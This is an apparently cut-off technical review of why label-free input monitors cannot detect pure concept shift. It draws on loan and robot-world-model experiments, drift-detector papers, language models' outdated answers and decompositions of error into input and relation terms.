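| 25% of outcomes flipped | 1.029 | 1.890 | 0.765 | 0.406 |

Flipping outcomes changed none of the metrics in any year. In 2013, 16 percent of the loans had actually ended in default. Flipping raised this share to 33 percent if the study chose the loans at random, yet the last row of the table is identical to the first. A companion study of fraud in 590,540 online purchases found the same pattern.

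The two middle rows are more informative because the inputs changed in both. All four metrics are the same in these rows, although the outcomes changed in only one. A lender who saw a PSI of 1.211 would know that the applicants had changed, but would have no evidence about whether the link between income and repayment had also changed.

Borrowers and lending standards changed so much after 2008 that the combined alarm reached its highest level, "critical", on the original data in 2011 and stayed there. By 2013, every version of the data was rated "critical". The noise even lowered the entropy and the KS statistic, so the damaged data looked closer to normal than the original on those two metrics.

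### What a guaranteed result is worth

All of these experiments changed only the labels, which the monitor never reads. Their results therefore follow from the two-world argument, and running the test on a hundred more datasets would produce the same result. This means the agreement between the three studies adds almost nothing to the case for the theorem. Sanderink makes the same point, calling the result on relabelled images "mechanically guaranteed", and the loan study describes its own zero as a "structural verification".

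The tests are still useful for checking software. Labels can leak into a monitoring system through the sampling, the preprocessing or the choice of thresholds. If a monitor responds when only the labels have changed, something in the experiment has gone wrong. The permutation test revealed the problem with Covertype in this way. Without it, a reader might have taken an AUROC of 0.79 as a sign that the monitor could detect concept shift.

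An input monitor can miss a drop in accuracy of almost any size. The researchers chose how many labels to change, though, so their results don't indicate how large a drop to expect in practice. Permuting every label is far more drastic than the rewrite of RedNote's policy, which changed one label in five. The tests also don't measure how often p(y|x) changes in practice while p(x) stays the same. Measuring that would require following real deployments and recording both inputs and outcomes.

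### Claims to detect concept drift without labels

Several older papers report detecting concept drift from a model's uncertainty, without any labels. These results would contradict the theorem if the drift were a pure concept shift, so it matters whether the input distribution also changed in their data.

*Detecting Concept Drift With Neural Network Model Uncertainty* (Baier, Schlör and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that measures the uncertainty of each prediction with Monte Carlo dropout and passes the values to ADWIN, an algorithm that raises an alarm when the average of recent values changes. After an alarm, the method obtains new labels and retrains the model. The paper reports that, on two artificial data streams, the method detected every real drift, did not respond to the virtual ones and raised no false alarms.

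This result doesn't contradict the theorem, because the inputs clearly changed. Baier and colleagues created all of these drifts, real and virtual, by modifying the distribution of some features. They also ran a rival detector that compares each feature with its earlier values and never uses the model. It caught every real drift as well, taking half as long on one stream and a fifth as long on the other, although it raised 17 false alarms on the first and 11 on the second.

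If the formula linking the features to the target stayed the same, even the "real" drifts were covariate shifts as defined here. Real and virtual drifts would then differ in whether the features that shifted mattered for the prediction. Uncertainty can distinguish those cases because a network's predictions barely depend on a feature it has learned to ignore.

Baier and colleagues also tested the method on ten real datasets, where causes of drift included temperature, ageing sensors and the weather. On all ten, retraining after an uncertainty alarm gave better predictions than retraining equally often at regular intervals. For hourly bike rental demand, for example, the typical error was 130 instead of 145. However, nobody knows when, or whether, p(y|x) changed in these datasets, so the results can't show that the method detects such changes.

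Baier and colleagues state that their method can't detect a change in p(y|x) if p(x) stays the same. They assume that such changes don't occur in most real applications, but they don't test the assumption. The exemption for sarcasm and the new definition of hypertension are reasons to doubt it, at least where people write the rules that determine the labels.

### Margins and imitation

Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, make a bolder claim. They write that their method can "vicariously track changes to P(Y|X)" without labels. It counts the inputs that fall into a classifier's margin, the region near the boundary between two classes where the classifier is least certain. For a linear classifier with weights w and offset b, an input x is in the margin if

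|w · x + b| ≤ 1

The formula doesn't contain y, so new labels for the same inputs leave the count unchanged.

Sethi and Kantardzic illustrate the method with six artificial changes. The table shows the results for a linear classifier. The distance between the old and new inputs is the Hellinger distance, averaged over the features and scaled from 0 to 1.

| Change | Rise in error rate (points) | Change in share of inputs in the margin (points) | Distance between old and new inputs |
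|---|---|---|---|
| One feature drifts across the boundary | 19 | +43 | 0.33 |
| Inputs move away from the margin | 0 | −4 | 0.58 |
| Inputs move towards the margin | 5 | +42 | 0.58 |
| All features change drastically | 50 | −5 | 0.69 |
| An irrelevant feature changes | 0 | +2 | 0.27 |
| Tightly packed classes move apart from the margin | 41 | −72 | 0.82 |

The inputs moved in every row, so none of these is a pure concept shift. The method is good at telling apart input changes that look equally large. In the second and third rows, the inputs moved equally far in opposite directions, and only the move towards the margin caused errors. The count changed in response to that move but barely changed in response to the other. It also barely changed in the fourth row, where a drastic change caused the largest rise in errors. Sethi and Kantardzic consider changes like that rare and leave them to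 other detectors.

The claim about P(Y|X) seems to use the term in two senses. One is the classifier's own estimate of p(y|x). The mix of these estimates changes when different inputs arrive, and the margin count can track that mix. The other is the true p(y|x), which can change without affecting any of the estimates. Because an alarm only suggests a change, Sethi and Kantardzic's full method then checks the true relation by requesting labels for the next batch of inputs. It retrains the classifier only if the classifier's accuracy has dropped.

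In a third approach, described in *STUDD*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2021) train a student model to reproduce the predictions of the deployed model, the teacher, and track how often the two disagree on new inputs. They expect a change in p(y|x) to disturb the match between the models, and they report, based on experiments with 19 data streams, that the method can detect concept drift.

But neither model sees new labels after deployment, so they will disagree exactly as often as before on the same inputs, like the two networks in Sanderink's test. Cerqueira and colleagues acknowledge that without labels they are "restricted to use p(X)". They also define concept drift as any change in the joint distribution, so a method that detects only covariate shift still counts as detecting concept drift.

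In one artificial problem, Nguyen and colleagues rotated the boundary between two classes, and their monitor's AUROC rose from 0.5 to 1.0 as the rotation grew. This result doesn't show that the monitor can detect a change in p(y|x) alone, because the rotation must have moved the inputs as well. They matched the size of the rotation to that of a harmless movement of the inputs, measured in the model's features.

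### A benchmark of detectors

Independent comparisons of detectors are valuable because papers that introduce a detector usually test it on data that suit it. *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors* (Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues, 2024) reviewed ten detectors that never use labels and tested seven of them on eleven real-world data streams. It left out the other three because they were too slow or depended on chance. According to the loan study, the benchmark confirms that such detectors can't find a change in p(y|x) unless a covariate shift comes with it.

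Real data streams can't establish this limit on their own, because their p(y|x) is unknown and a missed change could have other causes. But the finding fits the rest of the evidence. The detectors in the older papers succeeded on data in which the input distribution changed, and a detector that responds to that change will appear to detect concept shift whenever the two shifts happen together.

To find out what such a detector responds to, one can apply the same change in the inputs twice, once with the old relation between inputs and labels and once with a new one. The loan study added the same noise with and without flipped outcomes, and its metrics didn't differ between the two cases in any year. Baier and colleagues' uncertainty scores would have to differ in such a test to show that they detect a change in p(y|x), but like any input-based score, they would be the same in both cases.

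## Unobserved causes of a changed relation

Concept shift in a live system has causes other than someone flipping labels at random. Sometimes people redefine the target, as the heart associations did with hypertension. Probably more often, the target depends on a variable missing from the input, and that variable changes.

Suppose a taxi company predicts whether a trip will take more than 30 minutes, and its model has a single input x, whether the trip is long or short. Traffic also matters, but the company doesn't record it. Write z for the traffic, which is either heavy or light. The probability that the model learns is an average over the values of z:

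p(y|x) = Σ p(z|x) · p(y|x, z)

Here p(y|x, z) describes the mechanism by which trip length and traffic together affect the duration, and p(z|x) describes how often each kind of traffic occurs on trips of that length. A change in either can change p(y|x).

In light traffic, 20 percent of long trips and no short ones take more than 30 minutes. In heavy traffic, 80 percent of long trips and 20 percent of short ones do. When the company trains the model, 10 percent of trips run into heavy traffic, whatever their length. The probability that a long trip takes more than 30 minutes is therefore 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.26. Roadworks then raise the share of trips in heavy traffic to 60 percent, and the probability becomes 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.56. Long trips still make up 40 percent of bookings, and heavy traffic delays a taxi as much as before.

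| | Trips in heavy traffic | Long trips over 30 minutes | Short trips over 30 minutes | Errors of a model without traffic data | Errors of a model with traffic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At training | 10% | 26% | 2% | 11.6% | 9.2% |
| During the roadworks | 60% | 56% | 12% | 29.6% | 15.2% |

Without traffic data, the best rule during training is to predict that every trip will take less than 30 minutes. This rule's error rate more than doubles during the roadworks, while trip distances stay the same. This is a pure concept shift, although the mechanism that determines travel time hasn't changed.

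If the company had recorded traffic, its model would flag long trips in heavy traffic. The roadworks would then cause a covariate shift, because traffic would be part of the input, and an input monitor would easily detect heavy traffic rising from 10 to 60 percent of trips. The model would still make more errors than before, because short trips are harder to predict in heavy traffic, but only about half as many as the model without traffic data. The same roadworks can therefore cause either kind of shift, depending on what the company records. The model that predicted COVID-19 deaths had the same problem, because its inputs did not include vaccination status.

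### When the hidden variable also affects the inputs

The trip lengths stayed the same because traffic didn't affect which trips people booked. If customers had started taking the train for long journeys, the inputs would have changed too.

*Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) sorts such cases using structural causal models, in which each variable is a function of its direct causes and random noise. In one example, severely ill patients are more likely to get a treatment and less likely to recover, so severity affects both the input (treatment) and the target (recovery). If severity isn't recorded and more patients become severely ill, the link between treatment and recovery can change even though the treatment works as well as before.

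Suppose doctors treat 90 percent of severe cases and 10 percent of mild ones, and that 60 percent of treated severe cases and 90 percent of treated mild cases recover. If severe cases rise from 20 to 50 percent of patients, recovery among treated patients falls from 69 to 63 percent. But the share of patients treated also rises, from 26 to 50 percent. An input monitor would detect that rise, although it couldn't show that severity was the reason.

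Whether the inputs change also depends on the direction of cause and effect. Barboza and colleagues show that a change in the mechanism behind the target leaves the inputs unchanged as long as the target doesn't affect any of them. How long a taxi trip takes has no effect on its distance, so a new speed limit would leave the model's inputs unchanged. Flu, however, causes the cough that the model uses as an input, so a change in who catches flu would usually change how many patients cough.

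Whether a mechanism or a hidden variable has changed depends on how finely one describes the problem. Barboza and colleagues mention patients who develop resistance to a drug, which changes the relation between dose and effect. If resistance counts as a separate variable, the mechanism is the same and only the patients have changed. Even the exemption for sarcasm can be described this way, with the current version of the rules as the hidden variable.

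### How common these shifts are

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, looked for such shifts in five real datasets of American census records and traffic. They trained models on data from one place or year, tested them on another, and split the loss of accuracy into a part due to the inputs and a part due to p(y|x). Accuracy fell by more than 8 points in 169 pairs of training and test data. In 87 percent of those pairs, the change in p(y|x) accounted for more than half of the loss. The table shows five of the cases they examined more closely.

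| Prediction | Training data | Test data | Accuracy lost (points) | Share of loss from the changed relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income of at least $50,000 | California | Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Taxi trip of at least 30 minutes | New York City | Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska | Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Severity of a road accident | California | Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
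| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 | New York, 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |

Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables are the main reason, and they tested this on the income model. They first looked for the people for whom the predictions of a model trained in California and one trained in Puerto Rico differed most. These were mainly graduates in fields such as management, business and education. Jobs in these fields require a lot of communication, and most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish, so the researchers added each person's English proficiency from the census database. The loss of accuracy shrank from 10.3 to 2.1 points.

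This is good evidence that a missing variable caused much of that shift. But it is hard to choose the variable in advance. Adding English proficiency did not significantly improve the same California model when the researchers tested it on South Dakota.

However, most of these comparisons are between places, while a deployed model usually stays in one place as time passes. The last row of the table is the only one that compares two years, and there the change in the inputs caused most of the loss. The 87 percent covers only cases in which accuracy fell a lot, so it doesn't show how often p(y|x) changes in general. These cases also weren't pure concept shifts, since the inputs usually changed as well.

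Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, got a rather different result on 15 prediction tasks from areas such as health, lending and education. Accuracy fell more where the class frequencies p(y) had changed more, with a correlation of about 0.7, but the loss had no clear relation to their measure of concept shift. In an exploratory analysis, they found signs that changes in the inputs might explain most of the rest.

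The two studies conflict less than they seem to. A change in p(y|x) can also change p(y), as it did after the exemption for sarcasm, so the correlation doesn't rule out concept shift. Gardner and colleagues also split many of their datasets by a personal characteristic, such as education or body mass index. If that characteristic is part of the input, the split can change p(x) but not p(y|x). Their results for income suggest that Liu and colleagues' example was extreme, because a model tested on a different region of the United States lost only 1.25 points.

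Both groups' tasks use tables, where a row records a few facts about a person or event and leaves out many others. Image labels, by contrast, usually come from a person who looks at the picture and names what is in it. The picture then contains nearly everything that determines the label, which leaves little room for a hidden variable. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, add that careful human labels are consistent from one image to another.

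This explanation is plausible, but it depends on where the label comes from, which the type of input indicates only roughly. A model that estimates house prices from photographs could become inaccurate when interest rates change, because photographs don't show interest rates. In content moderation, people assign labels by looking at the input, but RedNote's labels changed because the moderators' instructions changed.

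Zeng and colleagues also tried to fill in the missing information without collecting anything new about each person. They used a language model to turn census records into numerical features and added features from Wikipedia's text about the state's economy. That text is the same for everyone in a state, so a model trained on a single state can't learn what difference it makes. They therefore also trained the models on 32 labelled records from the new state. On the public health insurance task, the Wikipedia text then improved the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by an average of 1.4 points over 2,550 pairs of states.

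### A robot on a slippery floor

Friction is a hidden variable for a robot that relies on a camera. The same push moves an object farther on a slippery floor, but the floor may look the same. A robot's world model predicts what the camera will show after a given action, so that a planner can try out actions in the model before the robot moves. *Nothing to Disagree About* (Khan and Šiljak, 2026) tests whether the model's uncertainty rises when friction changes but the floor looks the same.

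The study used a simulated task called Push-T, in which a round pusher moves a T-shaped block, and a world model called DINO-WM. The model's image encoder, whose weights stay fixed, turns each camera frame into a list of numbers. Its predictor takes the numbers for up to three recent frames, the robot's actions, and the pusher's position and velocity, and outputs the numbers for the next frame. The predictor can infer the block's movement only from the images.

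Khan and Šiljak trained an ensemble of three predictors and used the spread of their outputs to measure epistemic uncertainty. They also trained a small network to estimate the block's position from the encoder's output. They then compared the predicted position with the true one in the simulator to get the physical error in pixels, on an image 512 pixels wide.

A world model can run in two modes, and a change in friction affects them differently. In an imagined rollout, the predictor starts from one real frame and a list of planned actions, then uses its own outputs as inputs for up to 50 steps. Planners use this mode to compare possible actions. In one-step monitoring, the predictor receives the last three real frames and predicts only the next one.

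If the floor becomes slippery during an imagined rollout, the starting frame and the planned actions are the same as they would be on a normal floor. The three predictors therefore produce the same outputs, and their disagreement can't change.

In monitoring, the real frames do show how the block moved. Each frame is a target at one step and an input at the next, as with the stock returns in Sanderink's data, so the theorem leaves open whether a monitor could detect the change. Khan and Šiljak tested this on 200 pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair had the same starting position and actions, but something changed partway through one of them. The table gives the typical ratio between the changed and the unchanged run.

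| Change | Physical error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | × 2.79 | × 0.77 |
| Pusher grips the block (friction from 0 to 2) | × 1.45 | × 1.07 |
| Sudden shove of 80 pixels, at the step when it happens | × 11.2 | × 1.00 |
| Different lighting, same physics | × 1.04 | × 1.13 |

On the slippery floor, the predictors' errors almost tripled, and they agreed with each other more than before. An alarm set to go off in 5 percent of unchanged runs went off in only 2 percent of the slippery-floor runs. Changing the lighting raised disagreement the most, although it had no effect on the block. The physical error of 1.04 in that row comes from the network that reads the block's position, which was slightly less accurate under the new light. The shove couldn't have affected disagreement when it happened, because it wasn't yet in the input. Two steps later it was in the input, and disagreement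 had fallen to 0.74 of its normal level.

The distance the block moves does not appear to explain the change in disagreement. In ordinary runs, disagreement tends to be higher when the block moves farther. The block moved about twice as far on the slippery floor, so the extra movement alone would have raised disagreement. When Khan and Šiljak compared only steps with similar amounts of movement, disagreement was lower on the slippery floor in all five groups.

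The encoder's output contains some information about the slippery floor. The researchers trained a small classifier to tell three-frame windows with the slippery floor from windows without it, and it reached an AUROC of 0.77. The inputs therefore did change, and the information was available to the predictors. Khan and Šiljak call the slippery floor a concept shift, and in imagined rollouts it is purely that. In monitoring, it also comes with a covariate shift, which a detector could have used.

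The researchers then tested whether the predictors use the block's movement by replacing the two older frames with copies of the current one, which removes all signs of movement. On the slippery floor, where the block had typically moved 46 pixels over the three frames, this raised the error of their own predictors by less than 3 percent. The fully trained predictor released with DINO-WM became 2.5 percent more accurate. When the researchers instead inserted older frames from a different run, errors rose by 6 to 65 percent. The predictors therefore use what the older frames show, but make almost no use of how the block moved between frames.

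The reason lies in the training data. On the normal floor, the block moves only while the pusher touches it, so the current frame and the next action are nearly enough to predict what happens. Friction was also the same in every training episode, so a predictor could fit the data well without learning to infer friction from movement. All three predictors learned from the same kind of data. Khan and Šiljak expect that a more varied ensemble would have the same problem, though they haven't tried one.

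They think training with varied friction would probably fix this case, but that the next robot might face a change in something else that was constant in training. Some legged robots already recover part of the missing information by estimating friction, payload and terrain from about half a second of their own recent movements, and they adjust how they move to match.

When the physics stayed the same in the robot study, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the physical error one step ahead, so it gave a fair indication of which situations were difficult. In imagined rollouts, where a planner would use it, the correlation fell to 0.22 by step 15. Unlike disagreement, the distance between the predicted frame and the observed frame did respond to the slippery floor. It roughly doubled, but it can be measured only after the outcome is observed.

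The study covers one simulated task, one encoder and an ensemble of only three predictors. The three were trained for about 5 percent as many steps as the released predictor and had more than twice its error on new data. Better predictors would disagree by different amounts, which could change how often an alarm goes off. The released predictor gave similar results in the tests on older frames, so poor training is unlikely to explain why the predictors make little use of movement.

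The measurements of physical error are also noisy, because the network that reads the block's position was typically off by 4.8 pixels, compared with a typical prediction error of 7.9. Correcting for this noise slightly increased the measured effect of the slippery floor, to 3.04 times the normal error. Finally, the classifier may have recognised the unusual paths of a sliding block instead of the friction itself, but that would still mean the inputs had changed.

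### Outdated answers from language models

The correct answer to a question can change with the state of the world on the day someone asks, even when a language model receives exactly the same question as before. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) measures how often this happens in five popular question sets by comparing their official answers with current facts. Among questions whose answers can change over time, the share with an outdated official answer ranged from 24 percent in Natural Questions to 64 percent in BoolQ, both released in 2019.

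In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's confidence reveals such changes. They wrote 3,511 questions about who leads a government, coaches a team, chairs an organisation or owns a company, and used dated Wikidata records to check whether each answer had changed since a model's training data ended. For example, Llama 2's answer to who coaches Paris Saint-Germain in 2026 was Thomas Tuchel, who had left before the model's training data ended in 2022. The correct answer was Luis Enrique.

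Each question names a year, so the input differs slightly from what it was before the change. A model could in principle become less confident on any question that names a year after its training. The comparison therefore used only questions about such years, some with changed answers and some without, so that the year alone would not show whether an answer had changed.

Averaged over six models, each of 11 measures of uncertainty, correctness or consistency had an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.56 for separating changed facts from unchanged ones, hardly better than guessing. Part of the reason may be that these small models also got most of the unchanged facts wrong, so their uncertainty could be high in both groups.

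Of the outdated answers that named someone who had left before the end of training, 31 percent had lower entropy than the median correct answer. That share would be 50 percent if the models were equally confident in outdated and correct answers. The models were thus somewhat less confident when they gave outdated answers, but an alarm set at the 80th percentile of entropy still missed 55 percent of these answers.

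This lower confidence can't be a response to the change itself, because nothing in the model changed when the club hired a new coach. A more likely explanation is that jobs which change hands often have several past holders in the training data, and these compete as possible answers. A simple formula that uses only the history of a fact did better than all 11 measures. If the answer changed ρ times a year before the end of training, and the question is about a date t years later, the estimated probability of a change is

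1 − e^(−ρt)

A team that changes coaches every two years has a ρ of 0.5 and a 78 percent chance of a change within three years. An organisation that gets a new chair every ten years has a 26 percent chance over the same period. This formula reached an AUROC of 0.71 on facts that had changed at least once before the end of training.

Elbadry and colleagues did much better with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. They trained it on facts labelled as changed or unchanged and tested it on other facts, where its AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.93 depending on the model. This is consistent with the theorem, even though the probe uses only the question and the model, because its training labels contained information from after the model's training. From them, it could learn which kinds of facts tend to change. Its score is therefore a forecast that a fact has probably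 changed, rather than evidence that it has. If Tuchel had stayed in Paris until 2026, the same trained probe would have given the question the same score.

Such a forecast helps a system decide which answers to look up. In a simulation, a system that could check 20 percent of its answers caught 63 percent of the outdated ones when it chose them with the probe, compared with 49 percent with the formula based on past changes and 45 percent with entropy. Choosing at random, it would catch about 20 percent.

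The six models have between 2 and 9 billion parameters, and their training data end between 2022 and 2024. They are much weaker than current models, whose confidence may behave differently. Some groups of answers were also small. For facts that changed after the end of training, one model named a person or owner from before that point in only 18 answers across the whole dataset.

Newer training data may not fix the problem. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a study of questions about legislation, describes earlier tests of eight language models on medical questions where new evidence had changed the accepted answer. The models often gave the old answer because older publications dominated their training data.

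## How concept shift and covariate shift combine

Gardner and colleagues write that almost all real shifts are an unknown mixture of changes in the inputs, p(x), the targets, p(y), and the relation between them, p(y|x). A mixture can do much more harm than its parts, because the inputs may move to the cases where the relation has changed.

### Three parts of a rise in error

Write e(x) for the model's error rate on input x under the old relation, and e′(x) for its error rate on the same input under the new one. The average error was Σ p(x) · e(x) at training and is now Σ q(x) · e′(x), where q is the new input distribution. The change is the sum of three terms:

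input term = Σ (q(x) − p(x)) · e(x)

relation term = Σ p(x) · (e′(x) − e(x))

interaction = Σ (q(x) − p(x)) · (e′(x) − e(x))

Multiplying out the brackets confirms this, because it leaves only Σ q(x) · e′(x) − Σ p(x) · e(x). For continuous inputs, the sums become integrals. The input term is the change in error if only the inputs had changed, and the relation term is the change if only p(y|x) had. The interaction is the extra effect of both changing together.

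Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, with 99 percent of its inputs coming from region A and 1 percent from region B. It is wrong 5 percent of the time in both regions. Then every correct answer in B flips, from "yes" to "no" or from "no" to "yes".

| | Inputs from B | Error in A | Error in B | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At training | 1% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Only the relation in B reverses | 1% | 5% | 95% | 5.9% |
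| Only the inputs move | 50% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Both | 50% | 5% | 95% | 50% |

Either change alone raises the error by less than one point, but together they raise it by 45 points. The input term is zero because B was no harder than A. The relation term is 0.01 × 90 = 0.9 points, and the interaction is 0.49 × 90 = 44.1 points.

The interaction is zero if the error changes by the same amount for every input, because it then doesn't matter which inputs become more common. It is at most the total variation distance between the old and new input distributions, multiplied by the gap between the largest and smallest change in error. In the example, these are 0.49 and 90 points, and the interaction equals the maximum of 44.1 points.

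The interaction can also be negative. Suppose the moderators exempt most sarcasm while sarcastic posts fall from 40 to 10 in 100. The input term is −4.5 points, the relation term is +20 and the interaction is −15. The error rate rises only from 16 to 16.5 percent, although the model is now wrong about three in four sarcastic posts. If sarcasm returned to its earlier level, the error rate would rise to 36 percent without any further change in the rules.

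Social scientists use the same arithmetic to explain changes in averages. For example, *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) uses the Kitagawa decomposition to split a change in jobs' average exposure to AI into reallocation, redesign and the interaction between the two.

### An alarm that looks harmless

An input monitor detects the move to region B almost immediately. If it raises an alarm when at least two of ten inputs come from B, it catches 99 percent of such moves, with a false alarm rate of 0.4 percent. But the alarm is equally likely whether or not the relation in B has reversed, so the error rate after an alarm could be 5 percent or 50 percent.

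An estimate based on past errors makes the move to B look harmless, because the model used to be wrong there only 5 percent of the time. A model trained to predict errors would give 5 percent for both regions. Epistemic uncertainty would be somewhat higher in B, where training examples were rare. With 10,000 old examples, 100 of them from B, the estimated error rate would typically be off by 2.2 points in B and 0.2 in A. The larger uncertainty in B is a reason for some caution, but it is far too small to suggest a change of 90 points.

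Monitors designed to ignore harmless changes, such as the one by Nguyen and colleagues, can make this worse. Here the harmless and harmful shifts have identical inputs, so a monitor that learns to ignore the first will also ignore the second. A monitor without this filter would flag both, which at least gives someone a reason to check a few labels.

### Why reweighting fails

Reweighting the old labelled data, as one would under covariate shift, makes the same mistake as looking up past errors. Of the 10,000 old examples, 9,900 come from A, with 495 errors, and 100 come from B, with 5 errors. To match the new inputs, each A example gets a weight of 0.5/0.99, or about 0.505, and each B example gets a weight of 0.5/0.01, or 50. The weighted errors come to about 250 from A and 250 from B, or 500 in 10,000. The estimated error rate is therefore 5 percent, with a typical sampling error of about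 1.1 points, but the true rate is 50 percent.

In general, the reweighted estimate is Σ q(x) · e(x). This equals the old error plus the input term, so it leaves out the relation term and the interaction. Retraining on the reweighted data doesn't help either, because it makes the outdated labels from B count 50 times as much. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* mentions a variant that calculates weights only for slices of the data that matter to the model's loss. This avoids estimating weights over every feature, but the labels in each slice are still the old ones.

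Wilkins-Reeves, Darmon and Sinha (2026) show the problem in a simulation in *Estimate Level Adjustment For Inference With Proxies Under Random Distribution Shifts*. They estimated how common an outcome is in a new setting where it hasn't been observed, using a model's scores for that setting and both scores and outcomes from several earlier ones. Their estimate was the average score in the new setting plus the typical gap between outcomes and scores in the earlier settings, with the earlier data reweighted to match the new inputs.

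The experiments used the exact weights, so errors in the weights couldn't affect the result. When p(y|x) was the same in every setting, the confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. When it varied between settings, a bias remained regardless of the weights. More data reduces sampling error but not this bias. Under strong drift, the bias dominated the uncertainty for every method compared.

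Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues measure the bias in each earlier setting, subtract the average bias, and widen the interval to reflect how much the bias varied. They tried this on comments from 25 online publications, using a classifier's scores to estimate the share of toxic comments. The original intervals overlapped those based on human labels for only 64 percent of publications, while the adjusted intervals did for 96 percent. The adjustment also made the intervals wider, from 0.5 to 1.3 times the width of the label-based ones. They acknowledge that it can't correct a change unlike any in the earlier settings. If no region had reversed before, the earlier data would give no reason to allow for a 45-point error.

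### Comparing errors on shared inputs

Once some new labels are available, it is possible to ask how much of a known rise in error came from each kind of change. The relation term is hard to estimate directly, because it requires the new error rate on the old inputs, some of which may hardly occur any more. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, therefore compare the old and new relations only on inputs that are reasonably common in both settings. They define a shared distribution s(x) that is proportional to

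p(x) · q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

and then split the change in error into three differences:

from old to shared inputs, old relation = Σ (s(x) − p(x)) · e(x)

from old to new relation, shared inputs = Σ s(x) · (e′(x) − e(x))

from shared to new inputs, new relation = Σ (q(x) − s(x)) · e′(x)

Nobody can draw examples from the shared distribution, since it is only a device for the comparison, but reweighting real examples approximates it:

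1. Calculate the model's average error on labelled examples from each setting.
2. Train a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. This step doesn't use the labels.
3. Weight each old example by the classifier's probability that it is new, and each new example by the probability that it is old, after correcting for any difference in the number of examples. Inputs that the classifier can't place get the most weight relative to their frequency.
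4. Calculate the two weighted average errors, and subtract each average from the next.

The weighted average for the new examples requires their true labels. Without them, the reversed and unreversed versions of region B would give identical data, so the method would attribute the same amount to the relation in both. Cai and colleagues intend the method for situations with enough new labels to evaluate a model but too few to train one.

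In the example, region B makes up 2.9 percent of the shared distribution. The decomposition attributes 0 points of the rise in error to the move from old to shared inputs, 2.6 points to the change in the relation, and 42.4 points to the move from shared to new inputs. So it attributes 94 percent of the rise to the inputs, although the error would not have risen at all if the relation had stayed the same.

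Cai and colleagues' practical advice still works in this case. When the move from shared to new inputs accounts for most of the loss, they suggest collecting labelled examples of the newly common inputs and retraining, which would fix region B. Reweighting the old data in response to a diagnosis of "input shift" would fix nothing.

The result also depends on the definition of "shared". Cai and colleagues mention an alternative that includes every input whose old and new frequencies differ by less than a chosen factor, weighted in proportion to p(x) + q(x). Region B has become 50 times as common, so the relation accounts for 23 points if the factor is 100 and for none if it is 10. Cai and colleagues found that the definition did not much affect their conclusions in practice, but this example is extreme because everything that changed is in a region that used to be rare.

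If the old and new inputs don't overlap at all, there is no shared distribution and the decomposition is invalid. If they overlap only partly, it can attribute a change in the relation to the inputs. Suppose region B had never occurred in training. The decomposition would then attribute all 45 points to the inputs, whether the relation in B had reversed or the model had guessed badly on unfamiliar inputs, because there would be no old relation in B to compare with. *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (2026) describes the opposite mistake in methods that swap models between datasets. A swapped model makes errors on inputs outside its own training data, and these errors can be mistaken for a change in the relation.

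### Results on real data

Cai and colleagues tried the decomposition on satellite images and on models that use census data to predict whether a person has a job. They created three of the shifts themselves, so they knew roughly what results to expect. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Training data and test data | Old to shared inputs | Relation | Shared to new inputs |
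|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, then Maryland, education left out | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| Only people up to 25, then everyone | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
| Too many people up to 25, then everyone | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 |
| Satellite images, ordinary training | 2.8 | 0.0 | 4.6 |
| Satellite images, adversarial training | 0.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 |

Selecting people by age changes p(x) but not p(y|x), because age is one of the inputs. The method correctly attributed almost none of the resulting loss in accuracy to a change in p(y|x). In Maryland, it correctly attributed most of the loss to a change in p(y|x), which occurred because the model lacked a relevant variable. Adding education as an input raised the accuracy there from 61 to 70 percent.

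Reweighting raised accuracy on the general population from 69 to 80 percent when the only problem was that the training data contained too many young people. The labels for older people in that dataset were still correct, unlike the labels for the old examples from region B.

Trying to remove one kind of shift can produce the other, as happened with the satellite images. DANN, an adversarial training method, teaches a network to represent images by features that look alike in the old and new data. It reduced the loss from changed features from 7.4 to 1.7 points, but the loss from a changed relation between features and labels rose from zero to 5.3 points, so the total stayed at about 7 points. A monitor that compared only these features would have less change to detect, even though the model was losing about as much accuracy.

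In *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments*, Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025) used the same decomposition to choose tests comparing a newer version of TabPFN with XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees. They took six census settings from the benchmark by Liu and colleagues. In three, such as California to Puerto Rico, the loss came mainly from a change in the relation between inputs and labels. In the other three, such as New York in 2010 and 2017, it came mainly from a change in the inputs.

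XGBoost was more accurate than TabPFN v2 under both kinds of shift, but its lead was smaller under covariate shift. Across nine datasets and four performance measures, XGBoost had an average rank of 2.25 among seven models, and TabPFN v2 had 4.25. Cheng and colleagues conclude that TabPFN v2 suits tasks with covariate shift better than tasks with concept shift.

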